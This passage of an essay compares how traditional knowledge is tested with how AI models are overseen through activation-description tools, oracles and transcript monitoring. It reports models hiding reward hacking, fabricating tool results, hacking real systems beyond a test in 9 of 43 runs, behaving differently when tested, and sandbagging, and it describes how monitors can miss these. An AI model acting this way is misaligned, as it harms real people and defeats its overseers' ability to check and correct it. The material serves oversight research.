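The false descriptions were still slightly useful because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word strongly affects the activation. When the researchers trained a system using only the part of each guess that described the end of the text, it scored 0.67.

False details can also carry information if the errors are consistent. Someone who always calls the post office "the bank" can still direct a friend who knows about the habit. If Portuguese villages tend to appear in a verbaliser's output when the original text is about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn that the villages usually indicate those crafts.

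Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that, to rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs text that identifies the activation but not text that explains what it does. They imagine a description with two claims, that the activation appears with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim alone might be enough for the reconstructor. If someone replaced the second with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score might hardly change.

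Changing the model's activations can expose such a mistake. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model output "Sacramento", which it probably would not have done if they had mislabelled the feature. The edited rhyme was a similar test, so it is much better evidence than the reconstruction score. But researchers knew what answer the California feature should produce, and they may not know what to expect from a model with a hidden goal that nobody has identified.

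*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. Denamganaï gave the reconstructor pairs of descriptions and checked which one produced the closer match to the real activation. The activation's own description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. The second result could be chance, because the sample was small and the standard error was 6.7 percentage points.

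Denamganaï assumed that the verbaliser's original description was true. Since many of its specific claims are false, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, and there is no reason to expect the original to do better in those. The test still shows that the round trip gives little protection against a single wrong detail, because the reconstructor never has to choose between similar descriptions during the round trip.

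*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed one claim at a time in a system's descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the method misses some claims that matter. In a separate experiment on a larger Qwen model, a researcher replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in each description at once. This lowered the reconstruction score by 0.22, even though about 90% of the original details were false. Changing the general topics and style lowered it by 0.07.

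These results may both be right, though they seem to conflict. If several details help identify the same activation, changing one will make little difference, but changing all of them will remove most of the information that identifies it.

Dingeto also found private codes in small artificial models, where the correct content was known exactly. The verbaliser used false wording that its own reconstructor had learned to interpret, but a separately trained reconstructor could not use it. Anthropic's paraphrasing test might miss such a code, because a careful paraphrase would keep the word "Lisbon" even if it stood for something else.

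### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers can ask exactly what they want to know, but they have to think of the question first. Someone investigating the language switches would have had no obvious reason to ask whether the model thought the user was Russian. The oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction.

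Researchers often test oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers chose the word, so they know the right answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* and found that they were right between 17% and 65% of the time. The oracles' stated confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In one example where the secret word was "blue", an oracle reported 100% confidence both when it was right and when it was wrong.

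Asking the same question twenty times worked better. In that example, the right answer came up in 75% of the repeats and the wrong one in 10%. Scoring each of 20 possible words instead of letting the oracle answer freely improved accuracy further, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal won't have such a list.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle does worse if it trains on activations from the same model it will examine. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model, which had not been taught a secret word, named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on models hiding the same word named it 35% of the time.

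A simple classifier could still detect the missing word inside the oracle that failed to output it. Perhaps the oracle had learned to treat the concept as background because it was present throughout training. Whatever the reason, a concept's absence from an oracle's output is poor evidence that the model does not represent it.

### Whether descriptions help an auditor

Descriptions with many errors could still be useful if they help people find problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training included text about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit many of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

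An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved this way. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations sometimes found the cause without seeing any of the training data. Agents with older tools had not done this reliably. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study.

The verbaliser had started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had also learned about the invented study and may have been recalling it as well as reading the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the cause of the misbehaviour, but it makes the success less clear evidence that the verbaliser can read activations accurately. The success also depended on the choice of layer, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models.

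A description also has to give the auditor information they could not get from the conversation. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They asked it to judge a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They worded each question in 32 ways and gave Qwen either the text or descriptions of a few of its own activations from reading the text. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

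So the activations contained information that Qwen could not report from the text, and the descriptions recovered some of it. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better with only the text. An auditor examining a small model could often get the same information by asking a more capable one, but this isn't possible when the model being examined is the most capable one available.

The researchers also tested whether a description of a model's activation could reveal why the model had made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. If Qwen got that question wrong, the researchers could remove the square and ask again to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to determine this from a description of Qwen's activation. The judge's accuracy improved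 only during the first 100 training steps, and changes to the system's design did not help. The activation may contain little information about what Qwen would have answered without the square.

A third test gave Qwen office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken. Sometimes it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that it represented the result as made up. But the scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of their system.

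### Attempts to repair the method

The most direct fix is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the descriptions against the text during the last 50 steps of training, and reward or penalise the verbaliser accordingly. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and performance on most other tests did not clearly fall. But when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, because a verbaliser can avoid most mistakes by saying very little.

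Like the reporter's training in the vault example, this reward can cover only claims that someone can check, in this case against the text. It may also make claims about the model's intentions more accurate, but nobody has shown that it does.

Training for longer does not solve the problem either. Every ability Bazzani and Mossing measured improved early in training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or how the model had solved a maths problem, although the reconstruction score kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that further training can replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

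Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the verbaliser. During training, simple classifiers learn to read chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. A new classifier can then check the verbaliser's claims. On Pythia-160M, a small model, the classifier ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. Developers have to choose the facts beforehand, so the method would not help them find a concept they had never thought of.

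### How much can be put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes another way to read activations, the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers used it to find, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word later. They averaged over many texts, so the lens can detect words that a model is inclined to say even if it never says them.

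The researchers could then change those patterns. When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that also required an intermediate step, such swaps redirected 54% to 70% of answers. Removing the ten strongest patterns at each point badly damaged the model's multi-step reasoning, but it could still do simpler tasks such as classifying text.

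At any one point, the lens found about 25 active concepts, which accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. The rest might still be expressible in words, because the lens can detect only single words and some ideas need a sentence. Variance is also a poor measure of importance, since changing this small part was enough to change the model's answers.

A score of 0.7 for a natural language autoencoder does not mean that its description has put 70% of the activation into words. If the part of an activation that corresponds to words accounts for less than 10% of the variance, most of the 60 to 80% that a reconstructor recovers must come from the rest of the activation. The reconstructor can fill in what the description leaves out because it has learned which activations usually go with which texts.

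The verbaliser could hide an unfamiliar concept in the same way. It writes in English and learned its style from Claude's guesses, which used familiar categories. If an activation represented a distinction that people have no word for, the verbaliser might describe it with the nearest familiar words. The reconstructor could still rebuild the activation, so the score would not show that anything was missing.

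Some of a model's processing may never reach the part the lens reads. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this processing to the brain activity that adjusts a person's posture without their noticing. The researchers accept that a model could carry out well-practised misbehaviour automatically, in which case the lens would miss it.

### What Anthropic relies on

Reading every activation would take a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes up to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a conversation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations so that one description could cover a longer stretch. Averaging helped reveal invented results, which left traces over many words, but made secret words harder to find because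 they showed up most clearly at a single point.

Anthropic has reasons to use these tools despite their faults. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes the company's interpretability team shifting from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people may learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

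According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

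## What the cases share and where they differ

The round trip left open whether the descriptions were true, and the tests in the other cases had gaps too.

| Case | Test | What it established | What it left out | Error made or avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micronesian navigation | Long voyages without instruments | The methods find distant islands | How navigators picture the voyage; how people first settled the Pacific | False dismissal, since corrected |
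| Bowhead whales | Microphones under the ice | Many whales passed unseen | Whether whales give themselves to hunters | Partial false dismissal, since corrected |
| Qinghao | Extracts tried on mice, then on patients | One compound clears malaria parasites | The theory behind the recipes; the herb's other uses | False dismissal avoided; false endorsement of the tea |
| *Aristolochia* | Long use | Little quick, obvious harm | Kidney failure and cancer years later | False endorsement |
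| Acupuncture | Comparison with shams and with no acupuncture | Patients in pain do better with it; the choice of points matters little | Whether qi exists; why shams help | Risk of endorsing the theory or dismissing the benefit |
| Astrology | Matching charts to people | Astrologers do about as well as guessing | Whether readings help clients | False endorsement avoided |
| Mochizuki's proof | Experts reading it | One step lacks an adequate explanation | Whether the step can be repaired | Undecided |
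| Riemann hypothesis | Checking by computer | The theorem is true | Which ideas make the proof work | False dismissal of an unreadable proof avoided |
| AlphaZero | Puzzles before and after a lesson | Champions found more of its moves | Whether they learned its concepts | Risk of false endorsement |
| The vault (thought experiment) | Questions people can already answer | The reporter is right about those | Whether it translates or imitates people | Risk of false endorsement |
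| Descriptions of activations | Round trip | The text identifies the activation | Whether each claim is true | False endorsement, if people take the score for accuracy |

False dismissals often began with the judges' own assumptions, such as the whale scientists' belief that a closed lead stopped the migration. False endorsements usually began with a real success, which people then took as evidence for something related. They trusted a tea because a purified drug worked, and they accepted Gladwin's mistake about a star's name because his account of sailing was careful.

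### What each test needs

An outcome test works only if people can see the result soon enough to connect it with its cause. A voyage gives a visible result within weeks, but *Aristolochia* damaged kidneys so slowly that practitioners had little chance of linking the damage to the plant.

People also have to agree on which result they want. *Why "Integrating" Western Science and Indigenous Knowledge Is Not an Easy Task* (Mazzocchi, 2018) describes a disagreement in Kakadu National Park in northern Australia, where the park's managers set out to promote Aboriginal burning and to conserve biodiversity. "Conserving biodiversity" could mean keeping the landscape that Europeans found, which Aboriginal fires had helped to create, or restoring the forest that some people suppose was there before anyone lit those fires. People who held different views of the goal could therefore disagree about whether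 the same burn had succeeded.

Matching tests need stable judgements, so researchers can save effort by first measuring how well the judges agree, as Dean and Kelly did with astrologers. The people who supply the right answers must also be reliable, but Carlson's volunteers had trouble recognising their own personality profiles.

A component test removes one ingredient and checks whether the result changes, so it depends on a good guess about which ingredient matters. Many acupuncturists think the designers of sham treatments guessed wrong. Researchers also ran a component test when they edited a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" and watched the rhyme change, and they had to guess where in the model the plan was.

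A formal check requires everyone to read the statement being proved in the same way. They don't have to agree on anything in the proof, or understand any of it. Few claims outside mathematics have a statement that everyone reads the same way.

Testing a translation requires evidence that does not come from the translator. Anyone could have caught the "Big Bird" error by comparing the star names with the sky. Anthropic's researchers also had independent evidence once they found the mismatched training examples that the verbaliser's descriptions had led them to suspect. More fluent descriptions from the verbaliser could not have replaced that evidence.

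Failing a test can also mean different things. Tu's group could have failed to find artemisinin because they bought the wrong wormwood. When Lean rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true. The astrologers' failure is harder to explain away, because they helped design the test and predicted they would get half the answers right, but got only a third.

### When most claims are unsound

How far to trust a claim that passes a test also depends on what share of the tested claims are sound. Suppose researchers test 1,000 remedies, of which 20 work. Their test passes 80% of the remedies that work and 5% of those that don't. So 16 remedies that work pass, along with 49 that don't. Of the 65 that pass, only about a quarter work.

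That is still a big improvement on 2%. The test isn't bad, but there are so many unsound remedies that even the small share that passes outnumbers the sound ones. If 200 of the 1,000 had been sound, 160 sound and 40 unsound remedies would have passed, so 80% of those that passed would have been sound.

A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would pass about 13 of the 16 sound remedies and two or three of the 49 unsound ones, so about 84% of the survivors would be sound. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, all 65 may pass again, leaving the proportion of sound ones unchanged. This is why the aerial survey of bowheads was more useful than another count from the same ice edge.

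The 935 remedies the researchers rejected in this example also include four that work. Whether that matters more than the 49 false passes depends on how much harm each mistake does. Missing a malaria drug that works could lead to many deaths, but so could trusting a useless one.

In practice nobody knows the starting percentage, but people can sometimes roughly estimate it. Most of the herbs on Tu's list did nothing for infected mice, so one promising result from such a list is weak evidence. Researchers in Alaska have confirmed several of the hunters' claims about where whales go, so the next claim of that kind deserves a higher starting estimate, but a claim by the same hunters about medicine does not.

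### Successes get remembered

History is not a fair sample of traditions, so we can't reliably estimate the starting percentage by counting how often a tradition turned out to be right.

Suppose people in a region try 1,000 useless remedies for an illness that clears up within a week half the time. They try each remedy on one patient, keep the ones that seem to work and try those again. After five rounds, about 31 remedies will have five cures and no failures by luck alone (1,000 × 0.5⁵). A visitor who collects local remedies a century later will hear about those 31 and their perfect records, but not about the other 969.

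Similarly, only the crews that survive a sea voyage can tell the story. In *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers publish successful experiments but not failed attempts, and that doctors record diagnoses but not the hypotheses they rejected. AI models learn from this lopsided record. For a long time, published studies of governments and Indigenous people managing wildlife together were also mostly success stories.

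The record of false dismissals is biased as well. We know that Sharp was wrong because some navigators were still alive to sail with Lewis. If the last of them had died in 1950, Sharp's limit of 300 miles might still look reasonable. When a dismissed practice died out before anyone tested it, historians have no error to report. So nobody can tell from famous cases whether people dismiss too much or endorse too much.

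Counting the attempts as well as the successes helps. Tu reported how many recipes and extracts her group went through, so readers can see that artemisinin was one success among a few hundred attempts. New predictions help even more, because nobody can select them by results that aren't known yet.

### Who sets the test

Some critics think that testing itself does damage. In *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge* (1995), the political scientist Arun Agrawal rejected the sharp division between the two kinds of knowledge and called for greater autonomy for the people described as indigenous. In 2002 Agrawal wrote about projects that collect useful knowledge in order to protect it. The collectors isolate a piece of knowledge and write it down, scientists confirm that it works, and only then does anyone try to protect it. Whatever seems useless to the collectors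 is left out. Agrawal doubted that the knowledge that remained was particularly indigenous.

Artemisinin fits this description closely. The researchers kept one compound and left behind the diagnosis, the mixtures and the theory.

The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy studied a failed attempt in the Yukon, in north-west Canada, to combine what Kluane hunters and biologists knew about a declining population of wild sheep. He argued that officials reduced the hunters' lived experience to separate pieces that suited a government agency, and that this left the hunters with less power than before. Nadasdy (2005), in *The Anti-politics of TEK*, also complained that most researchers took the benefits of such schemes for granted and only tried to make them run more smoothly. (TEK stands for "traditional ecological knowledge".)

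Mazzocchi also objects that when scientists judge another system of knowledge by scientific criteria, they assume from the start that those criteria are the right ones. He thinks this argument is circular because no neutral criteria exist. At Kakadu, Aboriginal burners treated each habitat differently and protected the rainforest from firestorms, but rangers considered the burning haphazard and sometimes told people off for burning at the wrong time.

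For some Indigenous thinkers, accuracy is only part of what makes something knowledge. *Sciences of Consent* (Whyte, 2020) draws on Anishinaabe traditions from around the Great Lakes, in which people gain knowledge by carrying out responsibilities to other people, animals and water. In these traditions, a study that ignored consent could not qualify as research, even if its measurements were perfect. None of the tests in the table would distinguish such a study from one done with consent.

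I think these critics are right about a good deal, and a community can follow its own practices for its own reasons. But when a decision affects other people, those people need some way to check the claims behind it. The International Whaling Commission sets quotas for a whale population that many countries care about. Its members could not all spend thirty years on the ice with Harry Brower, but they could examine the recordings.

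Wenzel (1999), in *Traditional Ecological Knowledge and Inuit*, similarly argues that analysts should apply the same rules to traditional knowledge as to other information, but take more care over ethics, because such knowledge often belongs to particular individuals. Ludwig, El-Hani and colleagues (2023), in *Transdisciplinary Philosophy of Science*, think people can verify Indigenous expertise without first deciding whether to call it science. They criticise the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who compared Inuit knowledge to his own knowledge of the New York subway and called "Indigenous science" pseudoscience. Many Arctic researchers also want to understand one particular place, so being local doesn't discredit Inuit knowledge. Calling it pseudoscience also encourages people to dismiss sound knowledge along with the unsound.

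Mazzocchi's circle is also less of an obstacle when both sides want the same visible result, because neither then has to adopt the other's theory. Sharp and the navigators disagreed about a great deal, but both would have accepted an island appearing on the horizon as a success. No test can settle the argument when the two sides want different results, as at Kakadu, and the question is then who gets to decide.

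Open checks should apply to the testers too. In Bali, the planners' schedule needed checking at least as much as the temples' schedule did, and the farmers had no way to insist that it be checked.

### What is easier with an AI model

An overseer of AI has some advantages that no anthropologist had, one of which is being able to repeat the same test many times. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

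That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11 to 35% if the runs were independent. Someone who watched only five runs would have about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. This kind of repeated test isn't possible with a navigator, who can't make the same voyage 43 times with no memory of the earlier trips.

Overseers can also change one detail of a scene and run it again. When the institute did this, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so an overseer who had only asked questions would have been reassured. Researchers can also alter the model's activations directly, as they did with the pattern linked to being tested.

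However, running one model 43 times does not give 43 independent results. As Liu and colleagues note, if training has built in a consistent error, every sample will reproduce it. Agreement among the runs is therefore even weaker evidence than agreement among astrologers, who had different teachers.

The third advantage is more complete records. Traditions go back a long way, but most of what their members did left no trace, while a company can keep a transcript of nearly everything a model writes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how extensively a company can search these transcripts. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It later discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. It then searched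 about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Incidents were so rare that if the second pass had wrongly flagged just one transcript in 1,000, people would have had to sort through about 9,200 false alarms to find four incidents. A reviewer with a higher threshold for flagging would produce fewer false alarms but might miss a fifth incident. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the models it was checking.

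### What is harder

People within a human tradition have a lot in common with the people who judge it. A Marshallese captain and an oceanographer can feel the same wave from the same boat, and both get cold and want to avoid drowning. Quine's linguist relied on this kind of common ground. Language models learned from human writing, so they largely share our words, but they don't share the bodies and surroundings that shaped how people use those words. As a result, we can talk to the models easily but have more trouble noticing misunderstandings.

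A more serious difference is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Qinghao works the same way in a trial as in a kitchen, and astrologers who take a test have every reason to do their best. In a March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the same possibility among its limitations. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK institute's hacking scenario, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

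Training can also shape a model to suit the test. Fortune-tellers learn to please their clients in a similar way, but far more slowly. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped write the vault thought experiment, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to do well on alignment tests.

The cases also differ in how fast their subjects change. Carolinian navigators could rely on stars that rose where their grandparents had said they would. In contrast, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of tasks models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. At that rate, if a study of a model took a year, as the Medicare acupuncture trial did, the newest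 model at the end of the study could handle tasks ten times as long as the studied model could.

Part of Anthropic's case for safety rests on experience with its earlier models, which is sensible because successive models have much in common. But the report also acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looked much more promising than judging a single model at release.

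Finally, the results that matter most may come late or stay hidden. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, though it had left a clear trace. Anthropic's report also describes *diffuse sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. Suppose 30% of a research team's experiments would normally succeed, and a model lowers this to 27%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, the team would need about 3,500 experiments with the model and 3,500 without it. They would see nothing odd in any single experiment, just as the herbalist with one poisoned patient every five years sees nothing odd in any single case.

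### METR's October review

Anthropic argued in its August report that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

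Overseers can test whether a model can do something by asking it to, although the model might hide its ability. Nobody has an equally direct test of its aims. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The reassuring part of their verdict therefore depends on the models' abilities, which are growing quickly, so it will get weaker even if the models' aims stay the same.

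The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful outsider reading the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

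METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time the public could see less of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

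Nadasdy worried about powerful institutions testing the knowledge of people with little power. With AI, the company that builds the model also holds most of the evidence, and the people who would suffer from a mistake are outside it. Cotra thinks many of the companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, so investigators should concentrate on producing more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.
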